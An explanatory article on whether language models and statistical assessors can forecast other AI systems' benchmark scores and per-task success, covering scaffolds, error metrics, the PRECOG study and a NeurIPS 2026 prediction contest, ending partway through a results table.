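# Can AI Systems Predict the Task Performance of Other AI Systems?

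## What does it mean for one AI system to predict another's performance?

Performance prediction means estimating how an AI system will do on a test before it takes the test. Most such tests are benchmarks, which are fixed collections of questions or tasks, called *items*, with a rule for marking the results. Running a benchmark can be expensive. *Agent Psychometrics* (Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues, 2026) reports that a single evaluation of a coding agent on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 repairs to real software, costs $350 to $500 on average. With a good forecast, an evaluator could decide which runs to skip, and might get some warning about systems whose work people find hard to check. Early forecasts came from small regression models. Researchers now also use large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, so that one AI system predicts the results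 of another.

The *target system* is the one whose results are at issue, and the *predictor* is whatever produces the estimate. A predictor may be a language model that somebody simply prompts, a language model with extra training for the job, or a statistical formula with a handful of inputs. It does not run the target. (Language models can also forecast their own results, but a model may have information about itself that no outsider has, so that is a different problem.)

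### Why the scaffold counts as part of the target

A language model only produces text. To repair a program, it needs software that passes it files, runs the commands it writes and returns the output. This software is called a *scaffold*, or harness, and a model working through one is an *agent*. The rules of Stanford AIMS Lab's *The Predictive AI Evaluation Competition at NeurIPS 2026*, a contest in forecasting AI results, define a target as a fixed combination of model, harness, harness version and reasoning effort (a setting for how much the model works through a problem before it answers), so the same model in two harnesses counts as two targets.

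The same model can score very differently in different scaffolds. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) gives two scores for Claude Opus 4.5 on SWE-bench Pro, a harder relative of SWE-bench Verified: 45.9% in a standardised scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code, the developer's own coding tool. A forecast of 50% for "Claude Opus 4.5" would miss both results by four or five points, and knowing more about the model would not help.

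Some of these gaps are probably noise, though. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran seven models in three scaffolds and repeated runs of the same setup. On the 45 hardest tasks of SWE-bench Verified, changing the scaffold altered the outcome of 13% of tasks at the median, and so did rerunning the same setup. The real effects they found were specific to particular pairings of model and scaffold. With one model, the OpenCode scaffold scored 8 to 9 points below the other two on the larger, easier part of the benchmark, but with a different model it scored 14 points above one of them on the hard tasks. A predictor that adds a fixed bonus for each scaffold would get at least one of these cases wrong. Variation between reruns also limits how accurately anyone can predict single tasks. Someone with the full record of one run who predicted the same results for the next would be wrong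 on about one hard task in eight.

*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) estimated the reliability of rankings on nine agent benchmarks, meaning the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between the things ranked. For whole systems, each a model in a particular scaffold, reliability was between 0.94 and 0.99. For the underlying models, averaged over scaffolds, it ranged from 0.15 to 0.84 depending on the benchmark, and an unlimited supply of similar tasks would have raised it by at most 0.10. On some benchmarks, then, a model's performance is hardly stable enough to predict unless the scaffold is specified.

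### What there is to predict

The broadest prediction target is a *benchmark score*. In *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models*, Park, Mendes and colleagues (2025) had language models forecast a single score between 0 and 100 for GPT-4 or GPT-4o on a given dataset. Such a forecast can be right by luck, because overestimating performance on some items can offset underestimating it on others.

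Predicting *success on one item* is a stricter test because the predictor must give a probability for each question. An *assessor* is a predictor that learns from past results to estimate this probability without running the target system. Some assessors cover a single system, and *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) describes others that generalise across many.

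When the item is a long task for an agent, the predictor estimates the *success of a run*. Ge and colleagues predicted whether a coding agent's finished work would pass the benchmark's tests. The outcome depends on a chain of steps in an environment, and the tests sometimes check properties that the task description never mentions, so a predictor with only the description can miss what makes the task hard. Repeated attempts at the same task may also have different outcomes. Ge and colleagues used the majority outcome where a benchmark allowed several attempts, while the Stanford contest treats each attempt as a separate thing to predict.

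Finally, a system can predict the *kind of failure*. An agent that gives up and reports the problem and one that deletes the user's files both fail, but the second does more harm. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo (2025) note in *What should an AI assessor optimise for?* that an assessor can estimate any measurable outcome, such as the toxicity of a text or the safety of a self-driving car's journey.

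### What the predictor may know

An accuracy figure means little without a list of the information the predictor was given. At minimum, the predictor gets the target's name, and it often gets a few public facts too, such as the target's maker and release date.

The predictor can also be given a description of the test. Park and colleagues' descriptions covered the task, the source of the data, the metric and the prompting method. They left out the dataset's name and every reported result, which makes it harder for a language model to recall a published score instead of forecasting one.

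A predictor that sees the text of a benchmark's questions can judge the difficulty of each one. The Stanford contest supplies this text but replaces the benchmark's name with an anonymous code.

Past results are even more informative. They can be other systems' results on the same items, the target's results on other tests, or some of the target's own graded answers on this test. The contest releases up to 31 of the target's graded answers and scores the predictions after 0, 1, 3, 7, 15 and 31 of them. The estimate made before any are released is called the *prior*.

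At the far end, the predictor sees the answer itself, and prediction becomes close to grading. A predictor with both the target's answer and the answer key only has to compare them. One with only the target's answer is what Romero-Alvarado and colleagues call a verifier, which checks finished work, whereas an assessor must make its prediction before the target has produced anything. The key alone shows how long or intricate a correct solution is, but not what the target will write. Ge and colleagues measured the effect of adding the reference solution to the problem statement, using a predictor that worked from numerical encodings of the text. On a ranking measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the addition raised the result on SWE-bench Verified from 0.755 to 0.824, but made no real difference on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks (0.776 and 0.767).

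Using the correct answers to make the prediction is reasonable when designing a benchmark, since the designer already has them. But it doesn't help someone decide whether to trust a system with a new problem. *100 instances is all you need* (2024) observes that the answers are unavailable in practical use, because anyone who had them would not need to ask the system.

This differs from an older way of forecasting AI progress, which plots past scores against training compute or release date and extends the line. A trend line uses only one or two numbers about a system, so it gives the same forecast for any two systems that share them. It also needs past scores to fit, so it offers little on a test that nobody has run, and it doesn't distinguish between questions. A language model given the system's name and the text of the questions could in principle distinguish between such systems, forecast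 scores on a new test, and predict results on individual questions. But it might only be guessing higher scores for newer-sounding names, much as a trend line would, and only a comparison with forecasts based on release date can rule that out.

### Measuring the error

For benchmark scores, the simplest measure of prediction error is the *mean absolute error*, the average size of the misses. Forecasts of 70 and 50 against true scores of 60 and 54 miss by 10 and 4 points, so the mean absolute error is 7. Some studies instead report the root mean square error, which is the square root of the average squared miss. It gives more weight to large misses and is about 7.6 in this example.

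For single items, the outcome *y* is 1 or 0 and the prediction *p* is a probability. The *Brier score* is the average of (*p* − *y*)² over the items. Lower scores are better, with 0 being perfect, and predicting 0.5 every time gives 0.25. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that predicting the true probability gives the best expected score. If an item has a 60% chance of success, predicting 0.6 minimizes the expected squared error, whereas predicting 1 minimizes the expected absolute error.

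*AUROC* depends only on the order of the predictions. It is the probability that a randomly chosen success received a higher prediction than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting half, so 0.5 is chance. *Calibration* is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. For example, about 70% of the items with a prediction near 0.7 should be successes. The Stanford contest measures calibration by sorting predictions into ten equal bands and averaging the gap between prediction and success rate in each band, weighted by the number of responses.

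A predictor can do perfectly on order and badly on everything else. Suppose the target gets three of five items right, and the predictions are these:

| Item | Prediction | Outcome | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 1 | 0.4900 |
| B | 0.25 | 1 | 0.5625 |
| C | 0.20 | 1 | 0.6400 |
| D | 0.10 | 0 | 0.0100 |
| E | 0.05 | 0 | 0.0025 |

In all six pairings of a success with a failure, the success has the higher prediction, so the AUROC is 1. The Brier score is 1.705 / 5 = 0.341, which is worse than the score from predicting 0.5 for every item. The average prediction is 18%, which as a forecast of the overall score is 42 points below the true success rate of 60%. Someone could use these predictions as they stand to choose which items to give this target, but if they used them to decide whether the target is good enough to use at all, they would reject a system that gets most items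 right.

Miscalibration of this kind is often easy to correct, but doing so requires some graded results. Changing the five predictions to 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.20 and 0.10 would lower the Brier score to about 0.02 without changing their order or the AUROC. The opposite fault, in which predictions are right on average but don't distinguish between items, is harder to correct. For example, a predictor that assigns 0.6 to every item matches the average success rate exactly but has a Brier score of 0.24.

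### The baselines

The simplest baseline is to guess the same accuracy every time, and it is not always easy to beat. In *How Much Do Language Models Already Know About AI Systems*, Shan, Yang and Zhao (2026) compared baselines on 277 pairings of a system with a benchmark. Guessing 50% every time gave a root mean square error of 0.197. Using the average accuracy on other public benchmarks gave 0.199, and using the target system's own level on other benchmarks gave 0.203. Neither did better than the constant guess, probably because benchmarks vary so much in difficulty. Combining the target's level with other systems' results on the same benchmark reduced the error to 0.143.

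Release date is the natural baseline for ranking systems. In a different subset of the same study's data, the rule "newer is better" ordered 64% of pairs of systems correctly, compared with 50% by chance. Ordering 65% of pairs correctly is therefore almost no evidence that a language model can predict performance better than this rule does.

Predictions about individual tasks can be compared with two simple averages, both of which Ge and colleagues tested on coding benchmarks. For new tasks, they used each agent's average success rate on the old ones, which gave an AUROC between 0.66 and 0.73. This beats chance only because the pool mixes strong and weak agents; for any one agent, the prediction is the same on every task. For new agents, they used each task's solve rate among the other agents, which gave an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.85 without any information about the agent being predicted. Hard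 tasks are mostly hard for every agent, so a predictor with an AUROC of 0.85 on familiar tasks may have learned only which tasks are hard.

### Where the idea came from

The difficulty baseline already removed much of the prediction error in an early study, done before chatbots were in wide use. In *Predicting Performance for Natural Language Processing Tasks*, Xia, Anastasopoulos and colleagues (2020) tried to fill gaps in tables of published results, because testing every method on every language was impractical. They described each experiment by features such as the size of the training data, the average sentence length and the distance between the languages, and fitted a regression model built from decision trees to past scores on nine tasks. On the task of working out the grammatical structure of sentences, predicting the overall average missed by 17.7 points, the difficulty baseline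 (the average of the other systems on the same dataset) by 5.0, and the regression model by 3.5. On a translation task, the model also beat ten specialists who studied the same past results, with an error of 6.0 against their 7.3 on the usual scale of translation quality. It did poorly on data unlike its training records. For example, its forecast for translation from Mapudungun, a language of Chile and Argentina, into Spanish was wrong because the sentences were much shorter than any in those records.

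Xia and colleagues predicted aggregate scores. In *Training on the Test Set*, Hernández-Orallo, Schellaert and Martínez-Plumed (2022) objected that such scores do not show how a particular system will behave on a particular new problem. They proposed a model, called an assessor, that estimates the probability of a result *r* given a system with profile π in a situation μ. An assessor learns from test results, hence the paper's title. They wanted every deployed AI system to come with one. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues later argued that assessors could help with accountability, because an assessor is separate from its target and does not need to run it, so an outside auditor could build one.

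## Can a model forecast a score from a description of the test?

An assessor learns from past results, and a benchmark that hasn't been built yet has none. A language model can instead forecast a score from a written plan for the benchmark. It receives a description of the dataset and of how the target system will be tested, with any results removed. It estimates how hard the task is, sometimes after searching for related papers, and then predicts a score between 0 and 100.

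In an example from Park, Mendes and colleagues (2025), a study that has also appeared as *Look Before You Leap*, GPT-4.1 must choose between an explicit and an implicit method for solving a differential equation. The description states that the explicit method is always right, that large coefficients in the equations can mislead the solver, and that the prompt gives no step-by-step guidance. The predictor forecast an accuracy of 32%, and the actual accuracy was 21.7%. The forecast was below the 50% expected from random guessing, so the predictor had accounted for the questions being misleading, but it underestimated how misleading they were.

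### Building the PRECOG collection

To score many such forecasts, Park and colleagues assembled PRECOG, a collection of 2,290 descriptions from 1,519 papers, each paired with a published result. They started from an existing database of results tables and kept only scores of GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Papers often report scores on datasets introduced elsewhere, so a smaller language model, GPT-5-mini, traced the citation to the paper that introduced the dataset. It then used both papers to write the description, including any features that make the task hard. People checked 30 of the descriptions by hand and found no remaining dataset names or scores.

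The main danger is leakage, where the predictor reproduces the answer from its training data or finds it by searching. Park and colleagues therefore drew 1,523 of the records from papers from January to September 2025, after the predictors' training cutoff (the date their training data ends). GPT-5's own web search made about 70% of the source papers identifiable, so they also built a search tool that blocks those papers.

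The descriptions may still leak information about the scores. GPT-5-mini had the score when it wrote each description, because the score identified which table entry to describe. A low score could have influenced which difficulties the description emphasised, even though the number itself was deleted. The hand check covered names, numbers and unsupported statements, so it could have missed slanted emphasis.

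### How accurate the forecasts are

These are the errors on the 2025 papers, in points on the 100-point scale. The correlation shows how closely the forecasts rise and fall with the true scores, where 1 is perfect.

| Predictor | Mean absolute error | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all the test scores | 23.0 | – |
| Nearest neighbours among encoded descriptions | 21.2 | 0.22 |
| Qwen3-32B | 19.6 | 0.41 |
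| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning | 15.5 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5 | 14.6 | 0.62 |

GPT-5's error was a bit more than a third lower than the error from always guessing the average score. This is a fair achievement, because that average was calculated from the scores being predicted, which a real forecaster wouldn't know. Guessing a separate average for each metric is harder to beat. GPT-5 usually had a lower error than this too, but it sometimes did worse on metrics whose scores vary little, such as ROUGE, which measures word overlap.

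Memorization probably doesn't explain much of this. GPT-5's error was 14.7 on papers from 2023 and 2024, some of which may have been in its training data, and almost the same on later papers. Within the 2025 papers, the error was 15.1 for newly introduced datasets and 14.7 for established ones.

Forecasts with an error of this size can distinguish a test on which the target will score 45 from one on which it will score 80, but as Park and colleagues point out, the error is far too large to separate 73.2 from 74.0. Each forecast costs about a cent and takes about two minutes.

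GPT-5's forecasts also came with confidence ratings. On the records scored by accuracy, its error fell to 9.9 when Park and colleagues kept only the high-confidence forecasts. So a user can get better forecasts by discarding the doubtful ones, but will then have no forecast for many tests. Some of the improvement may come from which tests remain, though. If those tests mostly have similar scores, guessing the same score for all of them would also work better than it did on the full set.

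Six graduate students and a professor, all specialists in language processing or machine learning, tried the same task on 140 descriptions. Their error was 19.6, against 13.6 for GPT-5 and 21.7 for the average. They had two or three minutes for each forecast and could not look anything up, so the comparison is weak evidence of how well a specialist could do in an afternoon.

The strictest test used papers so new that search engines had not yet indexed them. Between 5 and 23 September 2025, Park and colleagues collected 79 results from 52 such papers, this time covering more of the GPT family. They discarded any forecast for which the search had turned up the paper itself. GPT-5's error was 15.0 without web search and 14.0 with it, compared with 25.5 when the average was used as the forecast. On the 23 results where GPT-5 put its confidence above 50%, the error was 9.3. These numbers are close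 to the main result, which makes leakage from the published papers an unlikely explanation for it. However, the descriptions were produced by the same procedure, so the concern about slanted emphasis still applies.

A benchmark designer could also vary the description and compare the forecasts. Park and colleagues gave the predictor descriptions of two sets of word puzzles from a radio show, one for callers to solve live on air and the other for listeners to work on for a week. It forecast that GPT-4o would solve 68% of the live puzzles and 14% of the week-long ones, and GPT-4o actually solved 65% and 6%. For a multiple-choice test modelled on the benchmark MMLU-Pro, it forecast 86% with five answer options per question and 60% with twenty-five. Only the ten-option version has a known result, 72.6%, and the forecast for it was 70%. These examples demonstrate the method more than they test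 it, because both benchmarks were already public and the predictor was told that the live puzzles were easier.

PRECOG shows that GPT-5 can judge the difficulty of tests to some extent, but provides much less evidence about whether it can tell systems apart. The main collection has two target systems, both from OpenAI, and a predictor that ignored which one it was asked about might have done almost as well.

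### What changed after 2024

An earlier attempt had mostly failed. In *Third-Party Language Model Performance Prediction from Instruction*, Nadkarni, Wang and Smith (2024) trained language models to predict how well another model would do on a task from the task's instructions. The target models included GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and three open models. For each target, they trained the predictor on the target's results on roughly 95 tasks, then tested its forecasts of the target's results on a dozen others.

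The forecasts generally had a root mean square error of about 20 points or more. RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019, did no better than predicting the average every time, and its forecasts mostly clustered around that average. The much larger LLaMA-13B did better, mainly on one of the two metrics, the share of answers that exactly matched the reference. On that metric, its error in forecasting GPT-4's scores was 22.4, compared with 36.4 for predicting the average. On the other metric, word overlap, its error was only about two points lower (22.1 against 24.2). Adding tasks from a second benchmark to RoBERTa's training made little difference.

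The drop from 20 to 14.6 overstates the improvement, because 20 is a root mean square error and 14.6 is a mean absolute error, which is never larger and usually well below it. But GPT-5 clearly beat its baseline, and RoBERTa did not. The fuller descriptions GPT-5 received can't be the main reason for its lower error, because when Park and colleagues gave the same descriptions to conventional regression methods, the lowest error on the 2025 papers was 20.8.

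Longer reasoning and the restricted search tool don't account for most of the gain either. Longer reasoning lowered GPT-5's error by 0.9 points on the 2025 papers, while the search tool lowered it by 0.7 and made Qwen3's forecasts worse. That leaves the predictor's general knowledge. GPT-5 has probably read many reports of how language models perform on comparable tasks, and it can apply them to a new task without being trained to do so.

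### When the questions exist but the answers do not

Someone who has already collected the test questions can also run the target on them and look at its answers without grading them. This isn't strictly prediction, since the target has to run, but it removes the need to obtain correct answers.

In *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction*, Ren, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2025) compared this approach with asking the model about the task. They tested GPT-4o and three smaller models on 316 tasks from 31 datasets, and scored each task by AUROC. For each row of a table, such as one patient's answers to a health survey, the model gave the probability of an outcome, such as diabetes. Ren and colleagues also gave each model a description of the dataset and the outcome, and asked it to rate how well it would do.

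The best signal was the standard deviation of the target's probabilities. Across the 31 main tasks, it accounted for about 60% of the variation in GPT-4o's AUROC and 27% of the variation in Llama-3.1-8B's. GPT-4o's self-ratings based on the description were less informative, and the smaller models' self-ratings did not correlate with their results.

The spread of a model's predictions helps forecast its score because a model that gives every patient the same probability cannot rank them, so its AUROC is exactly 0.5. Models often fail by giving almost the same output for every row. Anyone can see this in the outputs without knowing who has diabetes, but they can't see it from a description of the test. GPT-4o-mini's average AUROC was 0.72 over all tasks but 0.84 over those where the standard deviation of its predictions was at least 0.4.

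A wide spread does not guarantee a good score, because a model can assign high probability to wrong answers. Ren and colleagues found large exceptions. The method also requires the target's probabilities, which many commercial systems do not provide.

Descriptions are also limited because knowing a dataset's subject reveals little about a particular question within it. Only 19% of the variation in GPT-4o-mini's AUROC was between datasets, and the rest was between different questions about the same data. So a model that predicts one column of a medical table well may be useless at predicting the next. However, Ren and colleagues tested only one kind of forecast from descriptions, in which each target model rated itself. A stronger outside predictor such as GPT-5 might have made better use of the descriptions.

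### Predicting the effect of a change

In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can predict if a change will improve an existing system. They used small systems built for eight past competitions on the data-science site Kaggle, with tasks such as predicting taxi fares and identifying dog breeds. Three language models proposed 288 changes and wrote the code for them. Half of the changes were meant to improve the score, and half to worsen it while still looking reasonable. Excluding failed runs and unusable predictions left 269 changes to analyse.

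Five models then each predicted the new score from the task, the current code and its score, the proposed change and the edited lines. To compare tasks with different metrics, Bansal and colleagues divided every change in score by the standard deviation of the changes on that task. They then fitted a line to the predicted changes as a function of the actual ones. R² is the square of the correlation between predicted and actual changes, so 0 means no linear relation and 1 means a perfect one.

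| Predictor | R² | Slope | Right direction | R² ÷ slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.49 | 0.61 | 82% | 0.80 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.41 | 0.57 | 78% | 0.72 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.38 | 0.56 | 76% | 0.68 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 72% | 0.72 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.13 | 0.21 | 69% | 0.62 |

Chance would give an R² near zero. About 43% of the changes improved the score, so always answering "worse" would get the direction right up to 57% of the time. All five models predicted direction more accurately than that. Under a simple statistical model, the change that Opus 5.5 ranks highest would bring on average 70% of the gain from the best one available, so its predictions are already good enough to decide what to try first.

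Results varied widely between tasks. Opus 5.5's predictions had an R² of 0.94 for classifying toxic comments but only 0.39 for classifying dog breeds. On the dog breed task, it predicted that one change would seriously hurt performance, but the change clearly improved it. More reasoning helped the three strongest models and made little difference to the other two. Bansal and colleagues ran each change only once, so some of the unexplained variation is noise that no model could predict.

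Actual changes tend to be smaller than the models predict, so users should scale the predictions down. When Opus 5.5 predicts a gain of 1 standard deviation, the average gain is about 0.8. The last column gives this slope of actual on predicted changes, which is R² divided by the first slope and is below 1. The paper concludes from the first slope that every model underestimates the size of changes. For example, an actual improvement of 2 standard deviations corresponds to a prediction of about 1.2 from Opus 5.5. But any sensible forecaster who is unsure will produce a first slope below 1, because the largest results are partly luck, which nobody can predict.

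Other studies test only whether a model can predict which of two methods will do better. Bansal and colleagues report that language models in this earlier work picked the better method more often than chance, and that models trained on past outcomes did best on research ideas. Picking the better method is a different skill from predicting a score. If two methods score 62 and 58, a forecast of 80 and 75 ranks them correctly but is off by 17.5 points on average, while a forecast of 59 and 61 is off by only 3 points but ranks them wrongly. When both methods take the same test, misjudging its difficulty affects both forecasts, so the error largely cancels out in the comparison. It did not cancel out in PRECOG, which kept the targets nearly fixed and varied the test, so difficulty was the main thing to predict. Bansal and colleagues' own task falls in between, because the predictor starts from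 a known score on the same test.

### Systems that do not exist yet

A forecast about future AI has no particular system to describe, and is usually about when some system will reach a given score or how high the best score will be by a given date. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, asked six models, the newest being GPT-5.4, about 4,760 scientific advances made between January 2024 and March 2026. For advances after their training cutoffs, all six predicted dates that were too late, with median errors from 4 months for LLaMA 3.3 to 26 months for GPT-4o.

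Most of these questions are not about benchmark scores. About a quarter of the advances are in AI, and many of those are new methods from widely read papers. Some questions come from record scores on benchmarks such as GPQA Diamond, MMLU-Pro and Humanity's Last Exam, which test advanced academic knowledge. One is whether any system will reach 90% on Aider Polyglot, a code-editing benchmark, by June 2025.

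The six models averaged 64% correct on yes-or-no questions in the category "AI Benchmarks", among the best results for any branch of AI. But there were only about 59 such questions, and over the whole set a predictor that always answered "no" would be right 57% of the time. The models also estimated the dates of advances in AI better than those in biology, chemistry, physics or medicine.

The finding that the forecasts are too late needs a correction, because the set contains only advances that had happened by March 2026. GPT-5.4's training cutoff was August 2025, so every later advance in its test came within about seven months. A forecaster might rightly expect some advances within months and others only after years. The set leaves out the slow ones, so the forecasts for the rest would look too late on average even if they were reasonable. The narrow window also helps explain why always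 guessing the average date of the later advances did far better than any of the models.

This problem does not arise when the models answer questions that are still open. In April 2026, the best score on OSWorld-Verified, a test of using a computer, was 79.6%, and Wu and colleagues asked the six models when it would reach 83%. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.4% in May, earlier than any of them had predicted. This is only one question, but a cleaner example of the delay than the large set provides.

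On other open questions, some models made the more basic mistake of predicting that a record score would fall. For Humanity's Last Exam without tools, DeepSeek R1 predicted a best score of 64% in April 2027 and 62% six months later. GPT-OSS made a similar mistake for the version with tools. A record can't go down, so these models must have answered for each date without checking that their answers were consistent.

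Current AI forecasters do much better than this on general questions about politics, economics and world events. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI agents had probably matched skilled human forecasters on its test, ForecastBench (de Neufville, 2026, *Tetlock Among the Machines*). *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that professional forecasters at the forecasting site Metaculus beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A year earlier the gap was about 20 points.

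AI progress seems to be an exception. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) writes that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated it every year. In summer 2026, for example, they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of math problems, before the end of the year, and AI solved one. A single surprise at 5% is weak evidence, but Todd (2026) found the same pattern in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, which scored human forecasts against 18 months of events. Superforecasters, who have the best records on world affairs, were among those who underestimated progress most. AI researchers also underestimated it, but by less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

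Since people make the same mistake, it probably comes more from the subject than from how language models work. Forecasters, human or AI, who rely on past rates of change will predict dates that are too late whenever progress speeds up. Anyone planning with such forecasts has reason to expect AI systems to reach a given score sooner than predicted. How much sooner is hard to say, because a correction based on these 18 months would be too large if progress slowed.

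## What does a language model know about a named system?

Testing whether a language model can tell one system from another requires many systems evaluated on the same benchmarks, which PRECOG did not have. The Stanford contest, AIMS's *The Predictive AI Evaluation Competition*, posed this problem in autumn 2026. NeurIPS (2026), one of the main machine learning conferences, accepted it as one of its 16 competitions for the year.

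### How the contest works

Entrants submit code that predicts whether a target answered a question correctly. They can train it on public records such as AIMS's *Measurement Data Bank*, which holds 92 million graded responses from 781 systems on 270 benchmarks. The organisers then run the code on responses they have never released. For each response, the code receives the question's text and the target's name, maker, release date, scaffold and reasoning effort, but not the benchmark's name or the correct answer. It may call language models from five companies but may not search the web.

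The contest scores each pairing of a target with a benchmark separately. Half of the questions go into a pool from which the predictor can reveal graded answers, and the other half are for scoring. If B₀ is the Brier score on the scoring half with no answers revealed, B₁ the score with one, and so on up to the limit of 31, the final score is

0.1 B₀ + 0.2 B₁ + 0.2 B₃ + 0.2 B₇ + 0.2 B₁₅ + 0.1 B₃₁.

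These weights give the area under a curve that plots the Brier score against the number of answers plus one, on a logarithmic scale. The plotted values are 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, which are evenly spaced on that scale because each is double the last. With straight lines joining the points, each inner point counts fully toward the average height and each end point counts half. The step from no answers to one therefore counts as much as the step from 15 to 31, and half of the total weight falls on predictions made with three answers or fewer.

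### Starting from almost nothing

Ergun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Bayesian Methods for Uncertainty Quantification in Sparse AI Evaluation*, entered the contest without a language model. Their predictor starts with a rough guess at the target's success rate and gives that guess the weight of two graded answers. If the guess is *m*, and the target then gets *s* of *n* revealed questions right, the prediction is

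(2*m* + *s*) / (2 + *n*).

The guess is the mean of a Beta distribution, a standard way to describe uncertainty about a success rate, and the formula follows exactly from Bayes' rule. For *m*, Ergun and colleagues used the target's average success rate on public benchmarks. Where a target had too few public results, they used the average over all systems, about 0.507. Starting from that overall average, three correct answers out of seven give a prediction of (1.013 + 3) / 9, or 0.45. The distribution's standard deviation, which measures how unsure the predictor should still be after these seven answers, is about 16 percentage points.

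The starting guess soon matters little. After 31 answers it has 6% of the weight, so moving it from 0.1 to 0.9 would change the prediction by less than five percentage points.

On 79 pairings of a system with a public benchmark, the predictor's Brier score was 0.253 before it saw any answers, 0.223 after one, 0.187 after seven and 0.174 after 31. The public averages did not help. Guessing 0.5 for every system gave a contest score of 0.1996, marginally better than the 0.2003 from the averages. More than half of the pairings had to use the overall average, so this was a weak test of individual track records. But the result fits the finding by Shan, Yang and Zhao that a system's average on other benchmarks predicts its accuracy no better than a guess of 50%. Giving the averages more weight made the predictions worse, with a score of 0.209 when they counted as eight answers and 0.229 when they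 counted as 32.

The predictor also gives every question on a benchmark the same probability, which limits how low its Brier score can go. If the target's true success rate is *a* and the prediction is *q*, the expected score is *a*(1 − *a*) + (*q* − *a*)². Better knowledge of the target can shrink only the second term. For a target that gets 70% of the questions right, the first term is 0.21, and the predictor can score below that only if it can tell hard questions from easy ones.

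### Asking a language model for the starting point

Shan and colleagues entered the same contest with a predictor that updates in a similar way but starts from a better-informed estimate. Before receiving any graded answers, it prompts Claude Opus 5.5, a language model from Anthropic, to estimate what fraction of the benchmark's questions the target will get right. The prompt contains up to eight sample questions and the target's name, maker, release date, scaffold and reasoning effort. It also contains eight examples from public benchmarks, each with some questions, a system and that system's measured accuracy, to help Claude calibrate its estimate.

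The predictor then moves the estimate a quarter of the way toward 0.5, so 0.80 becomes 0.5 + 0.75 × 0.30 = 0.725. This reduces the penalty for a confident mistake. If the target's true success rate is 0.50, an estimate of 0.80 adds 0.09 to the Brier score, while 0.725 adds 0.05. If the true rate is 0.80, shrinking the estimate adds less than 0.01 to the score.

Claude's shrunken estimate, 0.725, counts as four answers. If the target gets three of the first seven questions right, the prediction becomes (3 + 4 × 0.725) / 11, or about 0.54, compared with 0.43 from the seven answers alone. After 31 answers, the estimate's weight falls to 11%.

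### Measuring what the model knows

Shan and colleagues measured the estimate's value as the number of the target's own graded answers that would be equally informative. They compared the estimate with a simple forecaster that, given *k* correct answers out of *n*, predicts (*k* + 1) / (*n* + 2). This is Ergun and colleagues' formula with 0.5 as the starting guess. The estimate is worth the smallest number of answers at which the simple forecaster's expected squared error is no larger than the estimate's.

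A few answers improve a forecast only modestly. If a target's true accuracy is 70%, the simple forecaster predicts 50% before seeing any answers, an error of 20 points. Its typical error is still about 17 points after four answers and about 14 after eight.

Claude's estimates had a root mean square error of 17 points on 277 system-benchmark pairs from the contest's public data, against 20 for a guess of 50%. The estimates were therefore worth four answers, with a 90% interval from 0 to 10. On 400 pairs from 44 other benchmarks, which Shan and colleagues downloaded after their final submission, the error was 13 points, against 25 for the guess, so the estimates were worth eight answers. The second result is more convincing because those benchmarks had played no part in development and the error was about half that of the guess.

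These errors mix up two kinds of mistake, since an estimate can misjudge how hard the benchmark is or how strong the system is. To isolate knowledge about systems, Shan and colleagues defined the *share known in advance*. For one benchmark, they took the errors of all the estimates and subtracted the average error. The share is then

*K* = 1 − Var(*e*) / (*r* × Var(*a*)),

where Var(*e*) is the variance of the remaining errors and Var(*a*) is the variance of the systems' measured accuracies. The factor *r* is the reliability of those accuracies, which Shan and colleagues estimated by comparing two halves of the questions. It discounts differences between systems that come only from the luck of which questions the benchmark happened to include.

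Suppose the accuracies on a benchmark have a standard deviation of 20 points and the remaining errors have a standard deviation of 10. The share is then 1 − 100/400, or 75%, with perfect reliability, and 72% with a reliability of 0.9. If every estimate were exactly 15 points too high, the share would be 100%, because the differences between the systems would all be right.

On seven benchmarks with at least 25 systems each, the share ranged from 50% to 89%. At 50%, the errors are still about 70% as spread out as the true differences between systems, while at 89% they are a third as spread out. So for some benchmarks, someone could have guessed most of what the test showed about the relative strength of well-known systems. After seeing initial results, Shan and colleagues chose the threshold of 25 systems and decided to subtract the average error, so they don't rank the benchmarks by their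 shares.

Other language models have similar knowledge. Shan and colleagues gave the same prompt to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, and measured how often each model ranked the stronger of two systems first. Across 4,181 pairs, the three models were right 77% to 80% of the time, compared with 64% for the rule that newer systems are better. Benchmarks with many systems dominated these figures. When every benchmark counted equally, the models were right 71% to 75% of the time and the rule 63%.

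### How much depends on the name

Nearly all of this knowledge is tied to the system's name. In a test on 666 pairings of a system with a benchmark, Claude ordered 82.0% of pairs correctly with the full description and 81.7% with the name alone, which is well within the margin of error. Both prompts included the same five sample questions. Stating the maker and release date added nothing measurable once the model had the name, but those facts may still be useful, since a name like "GPT-4.1" already indicates the maker and the approximate date.

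Removing all three is much more damaging. On an early sample of 71 pairings, Shan and colleagues compared these estimates of accuracy:

| Estimate | Typical error (points) | Correlation with true accuracy | Worth in answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | 21.7 | – | 0 |
| Opus 5.5, identity hidden | 21.1 | 0.28 | 1 |
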